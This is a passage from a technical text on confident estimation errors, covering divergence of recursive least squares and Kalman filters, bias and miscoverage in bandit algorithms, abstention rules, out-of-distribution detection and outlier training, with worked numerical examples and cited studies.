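Engineers encountered the stale-estimate problem in the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing state, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy measurements. RLS with λ = 1 has the same form as a Kalman filter for a constant state. In *Optimal Filtering*, Anderson and Moore (1979) say that a filter diverges when its calculated error variance stays bounded while its actual errors become very large by comparison, or grow without limit.

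Anderson and Moore give the example of a filter designed for a constant, with a noise variance of 1, when the real state takes a small random step after each measurement. After k measurements the calculated variance is about 1/k, while the actual variance grows in proportion to k. If the random steps also have a variance of 1, then after 300 measurements the calculated standard error is 0.06, but the actual error is typically about 10. The error grows because the state keeps drifting, whereas in the earlier example the state jumped only once and the error slowly shrank. Anderson and Moore describe the old data as saturating the filter, which can settle on a value far from the true state.

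The usual remedy is to include process noise, meaning random changes in the state, in the design. If the design assumes steps with a variance of 1, the reported standard error levels off at 0.79, which matches the actual standard error. Anderson and Moore show that weighting recent data more heavily has the same effect as assuming more process noise, so setting λ below 1 is a version of this remedy. They also show that if the only mistakes are in the assumed noise variances and the starting variance, and none of these is too small, the reported variance is never below the actual one.

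That guarantee does not cover a wrong equation for how the state changes. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, shows that the mean-square error can grow without limit and that assuming more process noise may or may not cure it. He also examines divergence caused by numerical inaccuracy in an orbital navigation problem.

### Choosing what to forget

With a constant λ, the estimator forgets at the same rate at all times and in all directions. Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie proposed a variable rate in 1981. Their rule keeps λ near 1 while the prediction errors are small and lowers it when they grow, so the estimate is steady in quiet periods and adapts quickly after a change. It also slows windup, because uninformative inputs tend to produce small errors. However, a large error from one faulty reading can make the method discard good data.

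Directional forgetting discards old information only in directions where new data arrive. In the version by Goel and colleagues, each step divides P⁻¹ into perpendicular directions and measures how far the new input extends along each one. It applies λ only where that extent exceeds a threshold, which should be larger than the noise-to-signal ratio. *SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024) restricts forgetting to the directions of the current input and proves upper and lower bounds on P without assuming persistent excitation.

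These methods prevent windup, but they also remove the warning it provides. Suppose varied inputs have brought the estimate to the true weights (3, 1), with P at 0.04 in every direction and σ at 0.1. For the next 500 steps, every input is (1, 1), while the true weights change to (1, 3). The outcome at (1, 1) is still 4, so the data show no change. At (1, −1), the estimator predicts 2, but the true value is now −2. With uniform forgetting at λ = 0.98, the standard error of this prediction has grown to 4.4, so the error of 4 is less than one standard error. With forgetting confined to the direction (1, 1), the standard error is still 0.028, and the prediction is wrong by about 140 standard errors.

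Directional forgetting is therefore a sensible choice for a controller that must not make sudden moves, but it is risky if people read P as a measure of confidence. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses RLS to fit linear models to transformed measurements of robots and other nonlinear systems, and it keeps P within limits. The paper also concedes that these limits weaken the interpretation of P as a calibrated measure of estimation error.

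Another recent method, from the paper on electricity grids, updates only when the inputs are informative enough. This stops windup but, as with directional forgetting, P stays the same between updates even if the grid changes. *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation* (2025) gradually removes the regularization that keeps the estimates near the starting guess. It proves that the estimates then reach the true coefficients, if these are constant and there is no noise. The inputs need not keep varying, but together they must have covered every direction. Inputs that always lie along (1, 1) never meet that condition, so the method still cannot recover the weights (3, 1).

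### Checking the prediction errors

The routine check compares recent prediction errors with the variance that the estimator itself predicts for them. For λ close to 1, the ratio

e² / [σ²(1 + xᵀPx)]

should average about 1, where P is the value before the update. With independent, normally distributed noise, the average over 20 observations exceeds 2.3 only about once in 1,000 such batches. In the stale-estimate example with λ = 1, the average over the last 20 observations is about 85. The very first error after the change is already about ten times its predicted standard deviation.

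The value of σ has to come from a separate source, such as the sensor's specification or a period when the estimates were known to be good. Recalculating σ from the same 20 errors will make the ratio close to 1, however large the errors are.

Anderson and Moore recommend checking that the errors are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, as well as the predicted variance. The mean is more sensitive to small changes than the ratio is. If the constant had risen by only 0.1, the ratio would average about 2 at first, below the alarm level, but the mean of 20 errors would be about 0.1, or 4.5 times its standard error. To check for correlation, one can compare each error with the next. In 100 independent errors, this correlation usually lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the drifting sensor's correlation of about 0.9 would be obvious.

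None of these checks detects the wrong weights (2, 2), because the errors are normal as long as the inputs stay along (1, 1). The tester has to examine the inputs as well. One way is to sum xxᵀ over a recent window and find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the inputs vary least. In this example that direction is (1, −1) and its eigenvalue is zero, so predictions along it rely on the starting guess or on data from before the window. Linear bandits use the same update and need this check too.

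A simulation can test the whole estimator before anyone relies on it. The tester keeps the recorded inputs, generates outcomes from known coefficients with realistic noise, changes the coefficients partway through, and records how long the true value stays outside the 99% interval. For the constant that jumps from 1 to 2 after 1,000 observations, the true value stays outside for about 160 further observations at λ = 0.98 and about 15 million at λ = 1. A second run should change the coefficients only in a direction in which the inputs rarely vary, since an estimator can recover quickly from the first change and miss the second entirely.

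## Testing bandit models

A bandit receives a reward only for the action it chooses, so its choices determine what data it gets. If it overestimates an action's reward, it chooses the action again, and the new rewards pull the estimate down. But it may stop choosing an action whose reward it underestimates, and then it gets no data to correct the mistake.

A bandit algorithm makes confident errors in its estimates rather than its choices. For example, it may produce a narrow interval for an action's average reward that excludes the true value. Researchers judge its choices separately by regret, the expected reward the algorithm loses by not choosing the best action in every round.

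### Four decision rules and a linear version

- **Greedy choice** takes the action with the highest average reward so far.
- **ε-greedy** does the same in most rounds but picks an action at random with a small probability ε, such as 10%.
- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** rules take the action with the highest total of average and bonus, such as the earlier margin √(2 ln t / n) for an action tried n times in t rounds.
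- **Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each action's average reward, draws one value at random from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw.

These rules learn about each action separately, which is slow if there are thousands of actions. A linear bandit describes each action by a list of features x and assumes that the action's expected reward is xᵀθ, with the same unknown coefficients θ for all actions. It estimates θ by least squares, so a reward for one action also changes the estimated rewards of the others.

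Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a region that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds at once. Let V = cI + Σxxᵀ, where the sum runs over the actions chosen so far and c is a positive constant. The region is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, made up of every θ with

√[(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)] ≤ r, where r = R√(2 ln[√(det V / det cI) / δ]) + S√c

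R limits the size of the noise, and S is an upper limit on the length of θ. The algorithm, called OFUL, then takes the action with the highest value of

xᵀθ̂ + r√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The matrix V⁻¹ is the same as P in recursive least squares without forgetting. Suppose a bandit has chosen the action (1, 0) 1,000 times and (0, 1) ten times, with rewards between 0 and 1, c = S = 1 and δ = 0.05. Its margin is 0.09 for (1, 0) and 0.89 for (0, 1).

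The guarantee holds whichever actions the algorithm chooses. This is hard to prove because each choice depends on earlier rewards, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues say that several earlier papers overlooked this dependence. The guarantee still assumes that rewards are linear in the features.

### A good action abandoned after one trial

Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.5, action B pays 1 with probability 0.6, and both pay 0 otherwise. A greedy algorithm tries each once. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A pays and B does not. A's average then stays above 0 because it includes one success, while B's average stays at 0, so the algorithm never tries B again.

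The model loses 0.1 rewards per round on average, or about 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. Its estimate for B stays at 0, although the true value is 0.6. The usual standard error of a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n), is also 0 at that estimate, so an interval based on it would have no width.

The total risk is higher than 20%. There is also a 0.2 probability that neither action pays at first. If the algorithm then breaks ties at random, the first action to pay keeps the higher average permanently. That action is A in 45% of these cases, which adds 9 percentage points to the risk. More initial trials reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. After 100 trials of each action, B's average is still below 0.5 about 2% of the time.

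With the UCB bonus, the algorithm tries B a second time by the seventh round. Even if A has given a reward in all five of its trials in the first six rounds, its total is 1 + √(2 ln 6 / 5) = 1.85, while B's is √(2 ln 6) = 1.89. While an action goes untried, its n stays fixed and ln t keeps growing, so its bonus eventually becomes large enough for the algorithm to try it again. In 10,000 rounds, the algorithm chooses A roughly 900 times and loses about 90 rewards by doing so.

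Thompson sampling also escapes. If it starts by treating all payment probabilities as equally likely, it chooses B with probability 1/6 immediately after the unlucky start. If B went untried for a long time, that probability would approach 1/4.

Some bonuses do allow an algorithm to abandon an action permanently. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also propose a bonus that depends on n but not on t. With this bonus, total regret stays below a fixed limit with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the algorithm runs. Otherwise, the algorithm may settle permanently on the wrong action.

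Abandoning a better action can even be part of an optimal policy. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and values future income less than present income. A seller who follows the optimal policy may still never learn which price is best. For example, if each round's income is worth 10% less than the previous round's, a gain of 0.1 in every later round is worth 0.9 now, so a trial that costs 0.1 is worthwhile only if it has more than an 11% chance of leading to such a gain. The seller can therefore be right to stop testing even though the estimate for the untested price is wrong.

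### Averages that are too low

Abandoned actions also distort the averages in a bandit's records. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that each action's average reward is, in expectation, at or below its true value under two conditions:

- **Exploit:** if the algorithm would choose an action given a certain average, it would also choose it given a higher one, with everything else unchanged.
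- **Independence of irrelevant options:** if the algorithm does not choose an action, that action's past rewards do not affect which of the others it chooses.

The bias is zero only if an action's rewards have no effect on how often the algorithm chooses it. Greedy, ε-greedy and a common UCB rule meet both conditions, and Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling. The bias arises because an action gets more trials after a lucky start, which bring its average back towards the truth, but fewer after an unlucky start, so its average is more likely to stay low.

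Three rounds of the greedy example are enough to show this. The algorithm tries A and B once each, then tries the leader again, or A if they are tied. Nie and colleagues' formulas for the bias give

- A: −½ · 0.5 · (1 − 0.5) · 0.6 = −0.075
- B: −½ · 0.6 · (1 − 0.6) · (1 − 0.5) = −0.06

They also ran simulations with two actions whose rewards had means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 rounds, the bias was −0.32 for greedy choice, −0.29 for the UCB rule and −0.25 for ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. With greedy choice, the bias was still −0.20 after 1,000 rounds because the algorithm had stopped trying one of the actions. With ε-greedy, the bias almost disappeared in long runs.

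One correction is to take two observations at each choice, using one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. Another is to model the selection rule. In short simulations, this left between 2% and 18% of the bias, but it requires knowing the rule and adding noise to the choices during data collection.

### Intervals that miss their stated coverage

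Ordinary confidence intervals can fail on bandit data even if every reward is recorded correctly. They rely on the number of trials of each action being nearly predictable in large samples. *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* (Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues, 2017) tested this with two equally good actions and 1,000 rounds. Under UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, the split between the actions varied widely from run to run, whereas a predictable split would have stayed close to even. ε-greedy often gave most of its trials to one action.

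They then simulated a trial in which 1,000 patients each received one of two equally effective treatments, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. Ordinary intervals for the average effect did not have their stated coverage. Intervals based on the theory of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues contained the true value nearly 100% of the time, whatever coverage level the user chose, so they were safe but wider than necessary.

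Deshpande and colleagues propose a correction that adds a weighted sum of the prediction errors to the ordinary estimate. They compute each weight without using the noise in that observation or later ones. The correction reduces bias but increases variance. In the simulations, the corrected intervals were wider than the ordinary ones but had better coverage, often matching the stated level. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) studies the same problem for data collected by a linear UCB algorithm.

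### Winners that look too good

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse this effect for decisions in general. If several options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard error, the winner's estimate is too high by the following amounts on average:

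| Number of options | Overestimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that if each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is never underestimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is at most the best option's true value. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

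Suppose an editor shows ten headlines to 1,000 readers each, and all ten have a true click rate of 5%. The standard error of each observed rate is 0.69 percentage points. The highest of the ten observed rates will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 6.1%. An ordinary 95% interval around that highest rate contains the true rate only about 78% of the time.

The overestimate shrinks if the options really differ. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an overestimate of 0.22 standard errors, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. The overestimate is also smaller when the estimates share errors, such as when a busy news day raises every headline's click rate.

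This is compatible with the result of Nie and colleagues, which concerns a fixed action averaged over all possible runs, whereas the optimizer's curse concerns whichever action leads in a particular run. In the three-round example, the averages for A and B are too low by 0.075 and 0.06 in expectation, yet the average of the leading action is too high by 0.195.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior information about the options. If earlier headlines had true click rates averaging 5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a winner at 6.1% would get a corrected estimate of about 5.4%. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, describes a second paper that reached a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior should come from. A site with a long record of headlines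 can estimate it, but there may be no such record for a new kind of action.

The correction can also change which option ranks first, because it lowers uncertain estimates the most. A UCB rule instead raises uncertain estimates the most, which makes sense for deciding what to try next. The resulting totals are deliberately high, so they should not be used as forecasts.

### Rewards that are not linear

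A linear bandit can be confidently wrong about an action it rarely tries, because data on other actions narrow the confidence interval for that action. Suppose a delivery firm has two routes to a customer, and the algorithm assumes that travel time is proportional to distance. The 1 km route takes 10 minutes because of traffic, while the 2 km route takes 5 minutes.

OFUL starts with the 2 km route because its wide initial confidence ellipsoid allows for implausibly good coefficients. After several trips of 5 minutes, it estimates 2.5 minutes per kilometre and switches to the shorter route. That route takes 10 minutes, so the estimate rises towards 10 minutes per kilometre, which makes the longer route look even worse. After 1,000 trips, the algorithm predicts almost 20 minutes for the 2 km route. If times vary by about a minute between trips, the standard error of that prediction is 0.06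 minutes. The algorithm never returns to the 2 km route, so it keeps losing 5 minutes per trip.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that OFUL can fail with just two actions, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More generally, it proves that any algorithm with the best possible regret on all linear problems must have regret that grows this way on some problem in which only one action departs from the linear pattern.

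The proof starts with a linear problem that has about √T actions, where T is the number of rounds. An algorithm with low regret can choose inferior actions only about √T times in total, so it tries at least one of them only a few times. If that action then becomes the best one, the algorithm gets almost no data that would reveal the change, so it still rarely chooses it.

As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues first test whether rewards are linear in the features. With d features, their algorithm samples d + 1 actions and checks whether the rewards of d of them predict the reward of the remaining one. If they do, it uses OFUL; otherwise, it ignores the features and uses UCB. The test works if most actions depart from the linear pattern, but it will probably miss the departure if only one action does.

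*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) considers a linear model that has d features and is wrong by at most ε for every action. It proves that a learner can find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by trying a limited number of well-chosen actions, but that doing much better can require exponentially many trials.

For 1,000 features, ε = 0.001 and no noise, about 7,750 trials are enough to get within 0.092 of the best action. But for some sets of features, getting within 0.002 of it takes at least 18 trillion trials on average.

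An ordinary regression avoids this problem if its test inputs come from the same distribution as its training data. Its average squared error then settles at about ε², without a factor that grows with the number of features. A bandit instead looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and the model's error on that action may be unusually large. A low average error on past choices is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate about the action it now recommends.

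*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) notes that earlier guarantees for models with this kind of error all allow regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A follow-up, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), studies models whose error can be large for poor actions but must shrink as actions get closer to the best. Average regret per round can then approach zero. This condition is hard to check in practice because checking it requires knowing which actions are nearly the best.

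### Rewards that change

An exploration bonus that works when reward probabilities are constant can react very slowly when they change. Suppose option A gives a reward with probability 0.1 and option B with probability 0.6, and the algorithm uses the bonus √(2 ln t / n). It tries A roughly once in 900 rounds around the 10,000th round, and once in about 110,000 rounds around the millionth. If A's reward probability rises to 0.9 just after one of these later trials, the algorithm may miss about 33,000 rewards before it tries A again.

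If B gets worse instead, the algorithm receives the evidence at once, since it chooses B nearly all the time. But B's average includes so many old rewards that it falls slowly, like the stale RLS estimate. Giving old rewards less weight helps in both cases. B's average falls faster, and A's effective number of trials shrinks while the algorithm isn't choosing it, so A's bonus grows sooner. The drawback is that the algorithm tries poor actions more often when nothing is changing.

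### Neural networks that understate their uncertainty

Many bandits use a neural network to predict rewards from a user's history or the text of a headline. Thompson sampling requires a distribution for each prediction, and a network can produce a narrow one even where it has little data.

Suppose a network predicts a reward of 0.5 for A, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.3 for B, whose true average reward is 0.6. If the standard deviation for B is 0.3, B's draw is higher than A's in about a quarter of rounds, and the algorithm soon corrects the mistake. If it is 0.05, B's draw is higher only about once in 10,000 rounds, so the algorithm rarely collects the data that would correct its confident error about B.

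*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018) compared approximate Bayesian methods for neural networks by using them for Thompson sampling. Many methods that had done well in supervised learning did worse when they had to choose their own data. Uncertainty estimates that were slow to converge were a particular problem, because the algorithm had to act on them from the start. Good calibration on a fixed data set therefore does not guarantee that a network will explore well.

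### Keeping some choices random

A bandit's ordinary records contain few data on the actions it rates poorly, so a test needs some choices that do not depend on its estimates:

1. Set aside a small share of rounds, such as 5%, and in those rounds choose every action with equal probability.
2. In every round, record the predicted reward and its interval before the reward arrives, along with the probability that the system had of choosing that action.
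3. For each action, compare the average prediction with the average reward in the random rounds.
4. Look separately at actions that the bandit rarely chooses, and at different periods and groups of users.

In the random rounds, earlier rewards do not affect which action is tried, so the averages do not have the bias that Nie and colleagues describe. In the greedy example, B would get about five trials in 200 rounds. There is a 99% chance that at least one of five trials gives a reward, which would contradict the estimate of 0. On the delivery routes, a single random trip along the 2 km route would take about 5 minutes instead of the predicted 20.

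Detecting smaller errors requires more data. If a site has ten headlines and 100,000 readers, and picks headlines at random for 5% of those readers, about 500 readers see each headline in the test. At a click rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. If a headline's true click rate is 5%, the test would probably reveal the error if the bandit estimated 1%, but not if it estimated 4%. If the best headline has a click rate of 6% and the average is 5%, the random choices produce about 50 fewer clicks than showing those readers the best headline would.

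The recorded probabilities make the other rounds usable too. Dividing each reward by the probability of the choice gives more weight to actions that the system rarely chose. With ten actions and 5% random rounds, each action other than the favourite has a probability of 0.5%, so its rewards get a weight of 200. A few observations can then dominate the result. In Nie and colleagues' simulations with ε-greedy, this method removed the bias, but its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain averages. Deshpande and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for a pure UCB rule, which gives every action a probability of 0 or 1. Adding random rounds solves that problem.

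Testers should estimate a winning action's reward using only random rounds that took place after it was selected. In the example with ten equally good headlines, the winner's rate would drop from about 6.1% to about 5% with new readers. Testers should also continue random rounds after launch, because rewards can change.

Some actions, such as giving an unsuitable drug dose, are too dangerous to choose at random. Testers can limit the random choices to actions that experts consider acceptable, but this leaves the bandit's estimates for the excluded actions untested.

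## Catching and reducing confident errors

The remedies that require the least work leave the model as it is and withhold some of its outputs. Others retrain the model, combine it with further models, or replace its confidence scores with limits measured on held-out data. Each remedy addresses only some causes of confident error, so it makes sense to start with those that require the least work and add others to correct faults found in testing.

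### Withholding doubtful outputs

Chow derived the basic rule for abstention in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, an abstention costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then costs 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only if p exceeds 0.9. In general, the model should answer only when p exceeds

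1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error)

If an error is 100 times as bad as an abstention, the threshold rises to 0.99. Abstaining usually takes up somebody's time. If reviewers can handle only 200 cases a day, the threshold has to be low enough that they get no more than that.

The abstention rule fails when the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose each error adds 10 to the total loss and each abstention adds 1. A spam filter gives 1,000 labels a probability of 97% each, but only 80% of them are right. Based on its probabilities, the filter should make 30 errors, for a loss of 300. It makes 200, for a loss of 2,000, which is twice the loss from abstaining every time. Temperature scaling can correct the probabilities on familiar inputs, so it should be done before choosing the threshold. It does not help with unfamiliar inputs, such as a fox that an image classifier labels "dog" with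 98% confidence.

For a regressor, the equivalent rule is to withhold predictions whose intervals are too wide to be useful. The straight line fitted to y = x² gave an interval 38 wide at x = 10. That interval did not contain the true value, but a user who needed an interval no wider than 20 would have discarded the prediction anyway.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector scores how well each input fits the training data, and the software rejects inputs that score too low. The score can be based on the classifier's confidence or on a distance, such as the distance to the nearest stored examples. Researchers usually set the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it accepts, called the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). "Positive" here means "accepted as ordinary", so a lower FPR95 is better.

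Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary inputs | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 OOD inputs | 20 | 80 |

Only 14% of the rejected inputs are OOD, so a reviewer sees about six ordinary inputs for every OOD one. Whether the detector is worth using depends on the costs of an error and a rejection. With Chow's costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, and a model that is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong on OOD ones, the detector reduces the total cost from 1,000 to 775. If only 0.5% of the inputs were OOD, it would raise the cost from 500 to about 638. The detector breaks even when about 0.7% of the inputs are OOD.

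The cut-off does not have to be 95%. At 99%, the detector would reject only 99 ordinary inputs, but it would also let more OOD inputs through. Users cannot work out how many more from a published FPR95. Detection needs little computing time and memory. The nearest-neighbour filter that Wu and colleagues added to an object detector took 0.3 milliseconds and 4 MB.

### Why detectors miss some inputs

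*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better scoring formula cannot make up for training a classifier only on its own classes. Distance-based detectors fail if the network's representation leaves out what distinguishes a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance score to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

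Confidence-based detectors have a different weakness, which is that they can flag a familiar photograph as new if it shows two known objects, because the classifier splits its confidence between the two labels. When the ordinary images were ImageNet photographs with several correct labels, the AUROC against new classes was only about 60%. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence-based scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

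To estimate how well a better score could detect OOD images, the team trained a linear classifier on the representations of both ordinary and OOD images, which a real detector cannot do. Even with their largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard set of new classes. This is not a strict limit, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but real detectors scored well below it. Keeping only the most useful dimensions of the representation improved one distance score by more than 10 points on average, but the best dimensions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

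Estimating how common each kind of input is in the training data does not solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of 86%, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. Scoring higher values as more likely to be OOD gives 92%, but that requires knowing which side the OOD inputs lie on.

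### Whether detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues studied mathematically whether OOD detection can be learned in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on ordinary data has an error that approaches the lowest possible as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if every pair is allowed, because ordinary and OOD inputs may then overlap. It can be impossible even without overlap.

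In the six-point data set, for example, the gap between 3 and 7 may contain rare ordinary inputs or only OOD inputs. The six points are compatible with both possibilities, so the detector is wrong in one of them whether it flags or accepts x = 5.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to work in every setting. They also prove that detection is learnable in narrower settings, such as when OOD images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style.

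*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Detection can still be impossible even when OOD and ordinary inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it is possible if OOD inputs always stay more than a known distance τ away from the region of ordinary ones. The paper's procedure accepts an input only if no permitted OOD distribution could have produced it. Given this separation, it accepts every input within τ of a training example. With the six points and τ = 2, the detector accepts inputs from −1 to 11 and rejects 100. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as data accumulate.

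This is in effect a nearest-neighbour distance limit with a proof. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and common test sets have convenient properties of this kind. But nobody knows τ for photographs, and there is no gap if the representation places foxes among the dogs.

A more practical reply to Li and colleagues is to measure distance in an earlier layer of the network. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, use the last layer before those built for the known classes, because they agree that those later layers can discard what sets an unknown object apart. Without any retraining, this gave AUROCs between 91.5% and 97.5% on four standard comparisons. In one example, a detector had labelled a giraffe "horse" with 96% confidence, but only about 0.2% of comparable boxes from ordinary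 images looked as unusual as the giraffe's. The method still depends on which features the earlier layers contain, so it reduces the problem Li and colleagues describe without removing it.

### Errors in the test sets

Published results for object detectors also depend on test images that are supposed to contain no known classes. Wu and colleagues checked 1,852 such images with a separate detector that recognises over 500 classes, and found known objects in 104 of them. Those objects made up 12.75% of the objects that a model for everyday photographs detected, and 13.77% of those that a model for BDD-100K, a collection of street scenes, detected. Removing the faulty images lowered FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for the first model and 5.58 for the second. These figures are estimates, because the separate detector also makes mistakes.

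The images used to set the cut-off had the opposite fault. About 17% of the BDD-100K images contained objects of unknown classes that nobody had labelled. If a filter correctly rejects a camel in one of these images, the evaluation counts the rejection as an error, so the cut-off has to be looser to keep the acceptance rate at 95%.

Both faults make filters look worse than they are. But Montoya and colleagues found that the usual scores also leave out unknown objects that get no bounding box, which makes the whole system look safer than it is. A practitioner should therefore measure a detector on inputs from the intended use.

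### Training on noise

An alternative to filtering inputs is to train the model to be unsure about examples that belong to no class. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. At each training step, their method alters every noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that confidence. The table gives the test error and average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

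| | Ordinary training | With plain noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Confidence on altered noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Confidence on house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Confidence on CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Accuracy fell only slightly on the other data sets too. On handwritten digits, for example, the error rose from 0.51% to 0.66%. The main drawback is computing time, because altering each noise image takes 40 extra steps. The method does not help with the similar classes of CIFAR-100, and the theorem about ReLU networks still applies. Random noise still makes the network 99.9% confident when multiplied by a large enough factor, but the median factor needed rises from 8 to 45.

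### An extra class that wins far from the data

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, do remove the far-away problem, by adding a class for OOD inputs. Let g₁, g₂, … be the features in the network's last hidden layer. An ordinary class's score is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. The extra class uses their squares:

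score of the extra class = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b, with every w positive

Far from the data, a ReLU network's ordinary class scores grow at most linearly, while the extra class's score grows quadratically and eventually exceeds them. Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction.

One feature, g = x − 5, is enough for the six points. Let B's score be g/2, A's −g/2 and the extra class's 0.1g² − 5. At x = 9, the probability of B is still 98%. At x = 15, B and the extra class have equal scores, and beyond that the extra class scores higher. At x = 100, the extra class scores 897.5 and B scores 47.5. The model now abstains there, which is correct in the fruit example but wrong in the river example.

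Some networks do not need this protection. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the features for each input, keeps the scores within fixed limits. Confidence can still be high, but it cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%.

### Training on realistic outliers

The proof does not cover OOD inputs close to the data, so Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate set of OOD images. The results of such training depend on the choice of images. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

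They also tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to divide its probability evenly among the existing classes on the OOD images instead of adding an extra class. Detection of new classes improved in most tests, but accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. A model trained to give low confidence on unusual images may also do so for a familiar object in unusual conditions, such as a dog in bad light.

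An extra class can work well when developers can foresee what the outliers will look like. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street scenes and trained a detector to find them. On real photographs of small obstacles on roads, this detector found 85% of the objects. A detector without this training drew a box around only 26%, even when a box counted whatever its label. On pictures from the web, which looked less like the training scenes, the new detector found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary one (57% against 61%) but raised less than a fifth as many false alarms. Its accuracy on known classes (mean average precision) fell from 42.2% to 40.6%.

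Wu and colleagues chose about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them. They then trained detectors further on these photographs mixed with the original data, treating the new objects as background. The table gives the number of false detections by the YOLOv10 detector for BDD-100K on 2,000 images without known objects.

| Detector | False detections | Reduction |
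|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,367 | – |
| Original with nearest-neighbour filter | 734 | 46% |
| Fine-tuned | 218 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned with filter | 127 | 91% |

The 91% reduction in false detections that Wu and colleagues report therefore comes from fine-tuning and filtering together. Fine-tuning alone lowered mAP by about 1 percentage point, from about 26%. At the usual cut-off, the filter also discards about 5% of ordinary detections. On the same task, false detections fell by only 82% for RT-DETR, a newer type of detector.

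The counts include every box with a confidence of at least 0.25, so they do not measure how many confident errors disappeared. However, average confidence on unknown objects that resembled known ones fell from 0.46 to 0.29 during fine-tuning.

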